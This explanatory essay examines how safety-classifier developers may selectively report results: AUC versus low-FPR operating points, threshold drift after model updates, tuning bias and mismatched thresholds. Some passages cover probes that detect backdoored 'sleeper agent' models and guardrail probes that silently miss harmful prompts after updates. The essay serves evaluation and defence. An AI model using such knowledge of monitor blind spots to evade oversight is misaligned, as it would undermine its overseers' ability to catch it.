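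According to *Random Disclosure Costs*, uncertainty about the costs of disclosure can also lead companies to disclose bad news. A developer might publish an unflattering figure because a large customer insists on it or because it wants a reputation for candour. An auditor who finds one unflattering figure in a report therefore shouldn't conclude that the developer has published all the others.

### When readers see only some of the results

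A developer may have more results than it can show. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of a salesman's many pieces of data, and shows that the salesman may then report only the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes that everything hidden is no better than the worst item shown, but still learns less than they would from seeing everything.

In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) study how much choice such a sender should have and find that limiting it can make disclosures more informative in some circumstances. For example, suppose a developer has ten independent results, each as likely to be good as bad, and can report only one. If it can choose freely, it can report a good result unless all ten are bad, which happens once in 1,024 cases, so readers learn almost nothing from seeing a good result. If a rule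 fixes in advance which result to report, that result is good only half the time, and readers learn something from it either way. With two results, free choice does less harm and can even help, because readers who see a bad result can infer that both were bad.

Points on one ROC curve are not independent, since a classifier that does well at an FPR of 1% usually does well at 2%. The developer therefore has less choice among them than in the example, but has more if it can also choose between metrics and test samples. Fishman and Hagerty's result is the main theoretical argument for mandatory reporting formats.

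Lack of space can explain why a headline or an abstract gives only an AUC, but not why a full technical report does, because the TPR at four FPRs takes up only four cells of a table.

Tests that readers don't know about are a bigger problem. Milgrom's main result assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In Lou (2023), *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, the sender can prove the outcome of each experiment but can't prove that it has revealed every outcome. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) adds an initial experiment that both sides see. The sender may then run more experiments in private and show only the outcomes it chooses, and the receiver doesn't know how many it ran.

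A standard benchmark on which everyone expects results resembles that initial experiment, and a developer's internal tests resemble the private experiments. Unravelling should therefore work much better for operating points than for whole tests. A reader who sees an AUC knows that the missing points exist, but cannot know about a second test set on which the classifier did badly.

Selectively published data may not look suspicious either. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a receiver who can't verify whether the sender left data out or how much data the sender had to begin with. The sender's best strategy is roughly to claim that the state of the world is better than it is, and to reveal a selection of data that looks like the full dataset would if the claim were true. A developer using this strategy would publish results for a selection of test items that look like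 the complete results of a better classifier.

### When readers are too trusting

A developer that has a result and could easily publish it can still gain by withholding it, unless readers assume the worst about missing results. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in laboratory experiments. A sender with private information decided whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act on what was or wasn't disclosed. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

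Grossman stresses that unravelling does not require buyers to have any experience with the seller, because they can work out what the seller's silence means by reasoning. The experiments suggest that many people can't or don't work this out until they have some experience.

Suppose three quarters of readers infer nothing from silence and assume every silent developer is at the average of 60%, while the rest reason correctly. If the developers at 30% and 50% stay silent, the careful readers estimate 40% for each, and the average estimate across all readers is 55%, which is higher than either developer would get by publishing. If only a quarter of readers were this trusting, the developer at 50% would publish, and the developer at 30% would stay silent and get an average estimate of 37.5%. The worst developer gains by staying silent as long as some readers are trusting.

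This seems the most plausible strategic reason for leaving out operating points. Customers who never learn about most misses get little of the feedback that made participants in the experiments more suspicious. Readers may also not notice the omission, because an AUC of 0.95 can seem to tell them how well the classifier works, whereas participants who received no report knew that something was missing.

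It is unclear how far the finding applies to classifiers. A bank that buys a safety classifier may employ experts who know exactly what an AUC leaves out and test the product before paying for it. The public and many journalists have no such experts to rely on, so a developer that mainly cares about expert buyers would have less to gain from an omission than one that mainly cares about its public image.

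### The case for habit

Many omissions may not be strategic. Someone who publishes results on a public benchmark needs to report the metric that earlier papers used so that readers can compare the results. If that metric is AUC, a reader who sees a TPR at an FPR of 1% has no earlier results to compare it with. A single number is also practical when there are many candidates. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) gives the example of researchers screening hundreds of potential biomarkers, who can't sensibly compare hundreds of ROC curves.

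A developer can also have a principled reason to leave the threshold out. The best threshold depends on prevalence and on how serious each kind of error is. Both differ between customers, and the developer may not know them. A developer that sells scores and lets customers set their own thresholds could argue that any published operating point would suit some customers and mislead the rest. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) makes a similar point in favour of AUC, which measures how good a detector is separately from how well someone chose its threshold. Comparing two detectors at a single threshold can also be inconclusive, because one may have fewer false alarms and the other fewer misses.

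The full AUC is harder to manipulate in one respect, because it leaves no cutoff to choose. To report the TPR at a single FPR, or a partial AUC (the area under only part of the curve), someone has to choose the FPR or where to cut off the curve. *Threshold-free Evaluation* objects that this cutoff is subjective. A developer free to choose it might pick the one at which its classifier beats its rivals.

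These are good reasons to publish an AUC, but not to publish it alone. Developers can report other metrics without making the AUC less comparable. Customers who set their own thresholds most need the curve, since an AUC doesn't show the error rates at any given threshold. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* itself reports error rates at one threshold alongside the AUC. Reporting results at several FPRs, or the whole curve, removes the worry about a subjective cutoff.

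According to *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023), antivirus vendors like to use the TPR at a given FPR. The paper includes a pair of ROC curves in which the detector with the higher AUC performs worse at low FPRs. Safety classifiers also have to run at low FPRs, so their developers could easily have adopted the vendors' measure instead of AUC.

Still, people follow conventions without asking whether they are good ones, and a researcher who copies the columns of an earlier paper's table isn't hiding anything. Habit is a believable explanation for any single omission, but it also makes deliberate omissions harder to spot. If half of developers never think of publishing their TPR at an FPR of 1%, the arithmetic is again the same as when half had not measured it, and developers whose TPR is 30% or 50% can safely leave it out too.

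### Telling strategy from habit

The explanations differ in which results should be missing and in what would make developers publish them.

| Explanation | What tends to be missing | When it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| No result | TPR at very low FPRs, for good and bad classifiers alike | When the test set has enough benign items |
| Fear of helping attackers | Deployed thresholds and operating points | In curves without threshold labels, and after a classifier is retired |
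| Limited space | All but the most flattering figures in headlines | In appendices and data files |
| Trusting readers | Weak results | When readers can test the classifier or learn about misses |
| Habit | Whatever similar papers leave out, for good and bad classifiers alike | When a reviewer or customer asks |

The most direct test is whether the missing results are worse than the published ones. For classifiers that anyone can download, an outsider can measure the TPR at an FPR of 1% on common data and compare developers that published that figure with developers that didn't. If omission is pure habit, the two groups should have the same average TPR. If half of developers omit the figure out of habit and the rest behave strategically, as in the example, the average is 80% among those that publish and 53% among those that don't. A gap that large would probably show up in a sample of only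 20 classifiers. With five that publish and 15 that don't, the standard error of the gap would be about seven points, ignoring error in measuring each TPR.

A gap would not prove that developers were hiding poor results, though, because careful developers may both build better classifiers and report them more fully. Comparing a developer with its own past avoids much of this problem. Suppose a developer reported the TPR at an FPR of 1% for one version of its classifier but not for the next, and a test shows that the TPR fell. Habit would be a poor explanation for the omission, because the developer had reported the figure before. One such case could be a coincidence, since staff and templates change, but a series of omissions that always coincided with a decline would be hard to explain innocently.

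Readers can also ask the developer for the missing operating points. A developer that left them out by habit can compute them from its saved scores in minutes. A developer worried about attackers can provide a curve without threshold labels or show an auditor the omitted figures in confidence. If the test set is too small, the developer can say how many benign items it contains. If a developer has published an AUC but refuses all of these requests, most of the innocent explanations no longer apply, and readers have much better reason to infer that the omitted results are poor. The refusal could still come from a legal department that turns down every request, whatever the results.

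## What an AUC figure does not show

Publishing only an AUC benefits a developer most when the AUC is high but the classifier performs poorly at the operating points that matter. This can happen even when the AUC is correct, because classifiers with the same AUC can have very different true positive rates at low false positive rates.

### Three classifiers with an AUC of 0.95

The example classifier's harmful and benign scores have the same spread, but real scores often don't. Let $b$ be the standard deviation of the benign scores divided by that of the harmful ones, and let $a$ be the gap between the two means, measured in standard deviations of the harmful scores. If both sets of scores are normal,

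$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\left(a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})\right), \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. To get the first formula, find the threshold that gives the chosen FPR and work out the share of harmful scores above it. The second follows from the pairwise definition of AUC, as it did for the example classifier.

The example classifier has $b = 1$ and $a = 2.326$. For other values of $b$, the AUC stays at 0.95 if $a = 1.645\sqrt{1+b^2}$, so $a$ is 1.84 when $b = 0.5$ and 3.68 when $b = 2$. The table shows the TPRs of all three classifiers.

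| FPR | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 62% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 75% | 50% | 16% |
| 5% | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| 10% | 88% | 85% | 87% |
| 20% | 92% | 93% | 98% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the classifier with $b = 0.5$ catches about a hundred times as many harmful items as the one with $b = 2$.

When $b = 2$, the benign scores vary so much that a few benign items outscore almost every harmful one. This could happen if the users include novelists and security researchers whose requests look more harmful than most real attacks. To avoid flagging them, the developer would have to set the threshold above the scores of nearly all the harmful items. When $b = 0.5$, many harmful items are so blatant that they score well above nearly every benign item.

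The classifier with $b = 2$ is still the best of the three at an FPR of 20%. It would suit a developer that wants a first filter that uses little compute and passes a fifth of its traffic to a more accurate classifier, but it would be a very poor choice for blocking messages outright.

A classifier with a much higher AUC may still catch fewer harmful items at a low FPR because of the shape of its ROC curve. With $b = 2$ and an AUC of 0.99, a classifier would catch 16% of harmful items at an FPR of 0.1% and 71% at 1%. The classifier with $b = 0.5$ and an AUC of 0.95 catches more at both rates.

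AUC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, so FPRs below 1% make up only a hundredth of the average. This limits what an AUC can guarantee, whatever the distribution of the scores. Because the ROC curve never falls, the area to the left of an FPR of $f$ is at most $f$ times the TPR there, and the area to the right is at most $1 - f$. Therefore

$$\text{TPR at } f \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\text{AUC}}{f}.$$

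An AUC of 0.999 guarantees a TPR of at least 90% at an FPR of 1%, but the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% could still be zero. With an AUC of 0.99, the TPR could be zero even at an FPR of 1%.

Measured curves can be much less extreme than these limits. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. One probe had an AUC of 0.917 and caught 40% of harmful prompts at an FPR of about 1%. Another had an AUC of 0.978 and caught 74%. The formula with $b = 1$ gives 36% and 70%, so assuming equal spreads would have given close estimates, though a reader could not have known that from the AUC.

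### Is AUC a fair average?

The table shows that AUC averages over many false positive rates that don't matter. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) argues that the average is also unfair, because it weights errors differently for each classifier.

Comparing classifiers by AUC can mean judging each one by different assumptions about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. When this cost ratio is unknown, one can give each possible value a weight, find the best threshold for each, and average the resulting losses. Hand shows that if the weights make the best thresholds follow the same distribution as the classifier's scores, the average loss is $2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC})$, where $\pi$ is the prevalence. Ranking classifiers by AUC is then the same as ranking them by this loss, but the weights differ between classifiers because their scores do. Hand compares this to measuring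 one person in inches and another in centimetres, and calling whoever has the larger number taller.

The weight that AUC implicitly gives to a range of cost ratios can differ substantially between classifiers, even though how bad a miss is doesn't depend on which classifier someone buys. On a balanced test set, the AUC of the example classifier gives 29% of the weight to cost ratios at which a miss is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm. For the weaker classifier from earlier, whose means are 1.5 apart, the figure is 11%.

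Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. Its default weights peak where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and they give only about 2% of the weight to the range where a miss is at least ten times as bad. The default is therefore a poor fit for rare harms, where a miss may be as bad as thousands of false alarms. Hand recommends that researchers who know more about how bad each error is use their own weights and report the default result as well.

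Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from assuming that someone always picks the best threshold. Users may not know how to do this, and a threshold that is best on one dataset may not be best on the next. Flach and colleagues instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen test item and treat every balance between the two kinds of error as equally likely. The expected loss is then

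$$\frac{1-\text{AUC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4},$$

and the weights are the same for every classifier. An AUC of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.275. Even a perfect classifier has a loss of 0.25, because a randomly chosen threshold is often a bad one.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't make AUC a good measure of a safety classifier. In real traffic, a randomly chosen item is almost always benign, and using its score as the threshold would give an FPR below 1% only about once in a hundred tries. No developer would choose a threshold this way. Both sides of the debate agree that AUC measures how well a classifier ranks harmful items above benign ones, but they disagree about whether it also measures the quality of the decisions that follow.

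Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, accept one use of AUC as consistent. If reviewers have time for only a fixed share of items, the threshold for flagging an item depends on the other items' scores, so it can reasonably differ between classifiers. But AUC treats every share as equally likely, which they think is rarely if ever appropriate. A developer whose reviewers can open 0.1% of conversations has no reason to average in results for opening half of them, and can instead report the TPR when the classifier flags 0.1%.

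Hand and Anagnostopoulos also estimated from a literature search that more than 6,000 papers a year used AUC, including about half of those with ROC curves. Researchers use AUC so widely, and for so many purposes, that reporting it is not by itself a sign that a developer is trying to hide something.

*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024), which defends AUC against a more recent critique, objects that the critics blame AUC alone for problems that every metric shares. This is partly right, since the TPR at an FPR of 1% doesn't show the TPR at 0.1% either. But unlike AUC, the TPR at a fixed FPR describes performance at a setting someone might use in the product.

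### Metrics for low false-positive rates

Carlini and colleagues faced a similar problem with privacy attacks, which try to infer sensitive facts about individuals. Suppose an attack identifies one in 1,000 of its targets with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. It is a serious threat to those few people, but its AUC is only 0.5005. At an FPR of 0.001%, its TPR is about 0.1%, a hundred times what guessing would achieve. An attack that did very slightly better than chance on everyone could have the same AUC, but it would be almost useless, with a TPR of about 0.001% at that FPR.

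Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at fixed, low FPRs and plotting the ROC curve with logarithmic axes, so that each tenfold change in the FPR takes up the same width. If a plot ten centimetres wide covers FPRs from 0.01% to 100%, those below 1% take up five centimetres, compared with one millimetre on an ordinary plot.

In *PSA*, a post on an AI safety forum, a privacy researcher asks people who build detectors for misaligned models to plot ROC curves on logarithmic axes and report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The post's main example is Anthropic's work on probes for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Most of the probes' AUCs were about 0.99. Anthropic had enlarged the part of the plots with FPRs up to 5%, which let the privacy researcher estimate the TPR at an FPR of 1% but not at 0.1%.

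Someone evidently from the team behind the probes replied, agreeing that the field needed better standard metrics. The reply included the main plot redrawn with logarithmic axes and a table of TPRs at the three suggested FPRs. The team provided these results as soon as someone asked, as one would expect if the team had omitted them out of habit. But the exchange was friendly and concerned a research tool, and a company might respond differently to questions about a product it sells.

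The probe results also show that a high AUC can mean little on an easy test. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions in the model's activations as detectors, most performed poorly, but the best had an AUC of 0.953. Anthropic found that the activations separated the trigger cases unusually clearly, and suspected that the training that created the sleeper agents might be the cause.

The TPR at a single low FPR can be noisy because it can depend on a handful of benign items. A partial AUC can reduce this noise by averaging the TPR over a range of FPRs, but if it covers FPRs up to 10%, nine tenths of the range is still above 1%.

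The area under the precision-recall curve also gives more weight to the highest scores. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC* (2024) gives a formula in which AUC is one minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at each harmful item's score in turn. The formula for the precision-recall area is the same, except that it divides each FPR by the share of all items flagged at that threshold and multiplies the average by the share of items that are benign. False alarms therefore count for more when the classifier flags few items. The drawback is that the precision-recall area, like precision, depends on prevalence.

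*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, uses another solution to compare monitors that screen for requests for help with biological weapons. The monitors save money by reusing computations the main model has already done. The researchers plotted the TPR against the logarithm of the FPR and measured the area under the curve between FPRs of 0.1% and 10%, which they call the log-space AUROC. On the log scale, half of this range is below 1%. The area is also less noisy than the TPR at a single FPR.

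The log-space AUROC, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is the average TPR over the FPR range, with equal weight for each tenfold change in FPR. The three classifiers with an AUC of 0.95 would score as follows.

| | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Log-space AUROC, FPR from 0.1% to 10% | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The new metric clearly separates the classifiers, but its value depends on the FPR limits chosen. For the classifier with $b = 2$, the average TPR is about 5% between FPRs of 0.1% and 1%, and about 50% between 1% and 10%. A developer that planned to run this classifier at an FPR of 0.1% could make it look better by raising the upper limit.

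The right FPR range also depends on the benign test items. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues included many harmless prompts that look harmful, and expected much higher FPRs on them than on typical user messages. An FPR of 1% in their test may therefore correspond to a far lower FPR in a product. They also published the ROC curves, so readers can consider other ranges.

### When the AUC stays the same but the operating point moves

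All of these metrics come from the ROC curve, which shows a classifier's performance at every threshold, but a deployed system uses only one. A change to the scores can move the system's operating point without changing the curve.

Suppose an update adds 1.3 to every score of the example classifier, and the developer keeps the old threshold of 2.326. The order of the scores is the same, so the AUC is still 0.95, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% is still 50%. But at the old threshold, the system now flags 15% of benign items, up from 1%, and 90% of harmful ones, up from 50%. If the update had subtracted 1 from every score, the FPR would have fallen to 0.04% and the TPR to 16%.

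Shire and Kim measured how much this happens with real models. They trained each probe on one version of an open language model and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them on a second dataset, making 18 comparisons. For each comparison, they trained five probes and split the benign prompts between setting the threshold and testing it in 1,000 different ways, so that the result would not depend on a single split.

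The FPR at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons, fell by at least half in one, and changed by a smaller factor in the other seven. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, was between the base version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and the version trained to follow instructions. The AUC fell by only 0.0058 in that comparison, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, and no other comparison had a larger change in AUC.

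In that case the TPR also rose, from 40% to 79%, so the update caused more false alarms but caught more harmful prompts. The one large fall in FPR, between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, was more dangerous because the TPR fell too, from 74% to 37%. The AUC barely changed, going from 0.978 to 0.973, so a developer that checked only the AUC would have had no reason to suspect that its classifier now missed more than twice as many harmful prompts.

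Shire and Kim also tried an existing rule that treats a probe as out of date if its AUC drops by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. The rule caught none of the 11 large changes in FPR. They then tested it on probes at many layers of the models in the first group of updates, alongside a check that estimates the new FPR from stored benign prompts. The AUC rule caught about 2% of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved, while the benign-prompt check caught 92%. The check also correctly cleared 90% of the cases with smaller changes.

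Most of the change in FPR came from changes in the average and spread of the benign scores. For the second group of updates, Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores for both and predicted the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, compared with 46 when they adjusted only for the average. These predictions used benign scores from after the update, so they explain the changes but could not have forecast them.

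The size of the problem in real products is uncertain. Shire and Kim built their own probes on open models with at most nine billion parameters, and assumed the developer would keep the same threshold after an update. Eight of the ten large rises came from the first group, which mostly compared base models with their instruction-following versions. Few companies would make such a change without retesting their safeguards. The second group, updates to instruction-following models and steps in their training, is closer to what a product goes through. In that group, the FPR at least doubled in two of nine comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In both cases where it at least doubled, the prompt format had changed along with the model, which may account for some of the rise.

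The same problem can arise when the data change instead of the model. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2024), from CMIH, a Cambridge group that works on mathematics for healthcare, warns that a test-set AUC reported alone can hide a shift between the validation and test data.

A developer can check whether its FPR has moved, without labelling anything new, by running stored benign prompts through the updated model and counting how many score above the threshold. If the FPR is off, the developer can choose a new threshold from the same scores. When Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts for each comparison in the first group, the average FPR returned to within 2% of its target. The TPR did not always recover fully. After the Mistral-7B update with the largest rise, it was 35% at the new threshold, down from 40% before the update. To measure that loss, a developer also needs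 labelled harmful prompts.

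## Choosing the threshold and the test data after seeing the results

A developer that tries several thresholds, test sets or versions of its classifier before publishing can report whichever combination came out best. Each published figure is then accurate for the test that produced it, but customers should expect worse performance. This can happen even when the person choosing is trying to be fair, because the best of several noisy results is usually a lucky one. It can also be deliberate, and the published figures may look the same in both cases.

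### Setting the threshold on the test data

Reporting a threshold's results on the same data used to choose it tends to overstate how well it works. The threshold that does best on a test set does so partly because of the classifier and partly because it happens to suit the particular items in that set, and this lucky fit does not carry over to new traffic.

For the FPR, the size of this bias is easy to work out. Suppose a developer has 100 benign test items and sets the threshold as low as it can while flagging only one of them. The threshold is then just above the second-highest benign score. A new benign item from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it has two chances in 101 of scoring above the old second place. The developer reports an FPR of 1% but should expect about 2%. With $n$ benign items, $k$ of them flagged, the expected FPR on new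 items is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1},$$

which is 1.1% for ten flagged items in 1,000 and 1.01% for 100 in 10,000.

A developer that searches for the threshold with the highest Youden's index (TPR minus FPR) has a similar problem. For the example classifier, thresholds of 0.96 and 1.36 have the same true index, about 0.75. On a test set with 50 harmful and 50 benign items, one will usually score higher by chance, and reporting the higher score overstates the index by about two percentage points on average. With 5,000 items of each kind, the bias is a tenth as large. A real search covers every threshold instead of two, so there are more chances for one to score well by luck.

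Medical researchers have measured this bias on real data. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) is a nine-question screening form for depression, scored from 0 to 27, with a standard threshold of 10. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) pooled data on 44,503 people from 100 studies and treated them as a complete population. About 10% had major depression. In this population, Youden's index was highest at a threshold of 8, where the TPR was 80.4% and the FPR was 18.0%.

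Levis and colleagues then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sample sizes, found the best threshold within each sample, and compared the apparent TPR at that threshold with the 80.4%.

| People in each sample | Average error in TPR, best threshold in the sample | Average error in TPR, threshold fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | +4.9 points | +0.2 points |
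| 500 | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | +1.8 points | −0.1 points |

Fixing the threshold in advance removed nearly all of the bias. The "best" threshold ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 people and from 5 to 11 in samples of 1,000. All of the samples came from the same population, so researchers who found different best thresholds in different groups of patients may have been trying to explain chance variation.

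The average error in the FPR stayed within one percentage point at every sample size. A sample of 100 contains only about ten people with depression, so each of them moves the TPR by about ten points, while each healthy person moves the FPR by about one. The number of items in the rarer class therefore matters more than the total. A developer with 10,000 test items should distrust a threshold tuned on the only 20 that concern a particular weapon.

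### When everyone reports their best threshold

A different bias appears when someone combines studies that each published only some thresholds. For *Selective Cutoff Reporting in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2017), Levis, Benedetti and colleagues obtained the original data from 13 of the 16 PHQ-9 studies with published results in an earlier meta-analysis. This let them compare the TPR in the published results with the TPR in all of the data, which covered 4,589 patients.

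| Threshold | Studies that published it | TPR from published results | TPR from all 13 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 78% | 89% |
| 10 | 11 | 85% | 87% |
| 11 | 5 | 92% | 83% |
| 13 | 4 | 82% | 67% |

In the published results, the TPR rises from 78% to 92% as the threshold goes from 9 to 11. This would be impossible on a fixed set of patients, because raising the threshold can't flag anyone new. But the figure for each threshold comes from a different group of studies. Researchers tended to publish results for lower thresholds when the questionnaire missed many depressed patients at the standard threshold, and for higher thresholds when it caught nearly all of them. This lowered the published TPR at low thresholds and raised it at high ones.

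The estimates are rough. At a threshold of 11, the 95% confidence interval for the published TPR runs from 58% to 99%, and for most thresholds the difference between published and complete results could be due to chance. But the reporting pattern explains the direction of the errors, and all 13 studies had published results for their own best threshold.

Choosing the threshold separately for each study made little difference on average, raising Youden's index from 0.75 to 0.77. It mattered much more in the five studies whose best threshold was below 10. In those studies, the TPR rose from 63% at the standard threshold to 88% at each study's best one, but the FPR also rose, from 11% to 26%. A reader who noticed only the TPR would have mistaken a mediocre result for a good one.

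*Selective cutoff reporting in studies of the accuracy of the Patient Health...* (Neupane, Levis and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 30 PHQ-9 studies and 11,773 people. Published results again understated the TPR below the standard threshold, by a median of six percentage points, and overstated it above, by a median of seven. The impossible rise in TPR at higher thresholds had almost disappeared, with a published TPR of 82% at a threshold of 10 and 83% at 11. Reporting may have improved, but the 2021 study also used stricter criteria, which excluded six of the original 13 studies.

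The error was only one point at the standard threshold, where 26 of the 30 studies had published results. When nearly everyone reports the same operating point, researchers have little room to choose. Safety classifiers use different score scales, so no single threshold could be the standard for all of them, but a fixed FPR such as 1% could.

None of this is evidence that the researchers meant to mislead anyone. Among the PHQ-9 studies that reported several thresholds and named a best one, 16 of 18 chose it by Youden's index or in a way that gave the same threshold. Applying that rule and publishing the thresholds around the best one is normal practice, but it would leave much the same record as searching every threshold for the most flattering result and inventing a reason afterwards.

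### ShieldGemma's "optimal F1"

Google's ShieldGemma is a family of open safety classifiers in three sizes. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) give two metrics in their technical report, *ShieldGemma*, for each classifier that outputs probabilities: the area under the precision-recall curve and the "optimal F1". Optimal F1 usually means the highest F1 that any threshold gives on the test set, but Zeng and colleagues don't define it, state the thresholds or say which data they used to find them. Google's model card repeats the figures, also without thresholds. Zeng and colleagues do explain that they used separate validation data to choose among saved versions of the model.

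Readers can at least see from the label "optimal" that someone picked the threshold. Luck probably adds little to these scores, because the test sets are fairly large. Google's own has 4,500 items, and the public OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat sets have 1,680 and about 10,000. In the PHQ-9 samples of 1,000 people, about 100 of them depressed, the bias in the TPR was already below two points.

The comparison with other classifiers is a bigger problem. Zeng and colleagues compare ShieldGemma's F1 at its best threshold with the F1 of classifiers that only answer yes or no, such as WildGuard, which have no threshold to tune. On this basis, the medium-sized ShieldGemma beats WildGuard by an average of 4.3 points of F1 over the two public test sets. The abstract lists this lead right after one measured in precision-recall area, without mentioning that the metric has changed. On ToxicChat, WildGuard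 has the higher F1, 0.708 against 0.694. A customer who can't tune the threshold might see ShieldGemma's average lead shrink or disappear, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

Some rivals that do output scores seem to have had the same disadvantage. Zeng and colleagues took the public-benchmark results for rival classifiers from earlier papers. For OpenAI's moderation service on ToxicChat, these are an F1 of 0.254 and a precision-recall area of 0.588. If both figures describe the same scores, 0.254 cannot be the optimal F1. Suppose that no threshold gives an F1 above $F$. At a recall of $R$, precision can then be at most $FR/(2R-F)$, or 1 where recall is too low for this limit to bind. Adding up these limits over all recalls gives

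$$\text{precision-recall area} \le F + \frac{F^2}{2}\ln\frac{2-F}{F}.$$

If no threshold gave an F1 above 0.254, the area could be at most 0.32. An area of 0.588 requires some threshold with an F1 of at least 0.46. At that threshold, ShieldGemma's lead over OpenAI's service on that test set would be at most 23 points, instead of the 44 in the table.

The comparison with GPT-4 is more even on Google's own test set of user prompts, where the team computed probabilities for both models and so could give each its best threshold. There the medium-sized ShieldGemma leads by only 1.8 points, 0.828 to 0.810. On the OpenAI Moderation data it leads by 11.6 points, but the table has no precision-recall area for GPT-4 there, which suggests that GPT-4's F1 came from yes-or-no answers. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the threshold may explain only part of the larger lead. Nothing suggests that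 Google intended to mislead anyone. Copying rivals' results from earlier papers is common and saves work, but it can easily leave only the new classifier with a tuned threshold.

### Quoting figures from different thresholds

At the public's threshold, the example classifier catches 88% of harmful conversations and flags 12.2% of benign ones. At the developer's stricter threshold, it catches 57% and flags 1.6%. The developer could advertise that its classifier "catches 88% of harmful conversations" and "flags under 2% of benign traffic". Each claim is true at one of these thresholds, but no single threshold achieves both.

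A reader who assumes that the 88% TPR and the 1.6% FPR come from the same threshold will greatly overestimate the classifier. If harmful and benign scores have equal spreads, a classifier that achieved both at once would have an AUC of about 0.99, not 0.95. A customer who chose the strict threshold would catch 31 fewer of every 100 harmful conversations than advertised. One who chose the lenient threshold would get about 106,000 extra false alarms per million conversations. In the extreme case, an advertisement could combine an FPR of zero with a TPR of 100% for any classifier, because every ROC curve starts at the first and ends at the second.

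A report can combine a mismatched TPR and FPR by accident. A research team might measure the TPR at a default threshold, while the product team reports the flag rate after launch at a stricter one. The classifier might also be updated between the two measurements. It is normal for the TPR and FPR to come from different data, because developers often collect harmful items from deliberate attacks and benign ones from real traffic. However, both rates must be measured on the same version of the classifier at the same threshold. It is hard to excuse a writer who knows they weren't and still puts them in one sentence.

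A table of optimal F1 scores can mix thresholds less obviously, because each test set may have its own best threshold. Suppose a developer tests the example classifier on two large sets, one 50% harmful and the other 5% harmful.

| Threshold | F1 when half the items are harmful | F1 when 5% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 2.08 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

The developer could report optimal F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.61, but no single threshold gives both. A customer who used the first threshold on the second set would lose 23 points of F1. More test data wouldn't help, because the difference comes from prevalence, not chance. If Zeng and colleagues found ShieldGemma's best threshold separately for each dataset, as the name "optimal F1" suggests, a customer with one fixed threshold couldn't expect to match a whole row of their table.

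### Choosing the test items

A developer can improve a ROC curve by choosing the test items, but not by choosing a threshold, because the curve includes every threshold. In the example, the developer could replace some of the benign items with recipes and holiday plans that score far below anything harmful, while keeping the classifier and the harmful items the same.

| Share of benign items that are very easy | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 1% |
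|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 50% |
| Half | 0.975 | 61% |
| 90% | 0.995 | 85% |

In the last row, an FPR of 1% on the whole set means flagging 10% of the original benign items. The threshold can therefore be much lower, and the TPR equals the TPR at an FPR of 10% on the original set. Adding very blatant harmful items would also raise the curve.

Including easy items in a test set is legitimate. Most real traffic consists of harmless requests that look harmless, so a random sample of it may be the best way to estimate how many false alarms a classifier will raise in a product. A set full of harmless questions about poisons and explosives better shows how the classifier treats chemists and novelists. The results mislead readers who mistake one kind of test for the other, or who compare two classifiers tested on different kinds.

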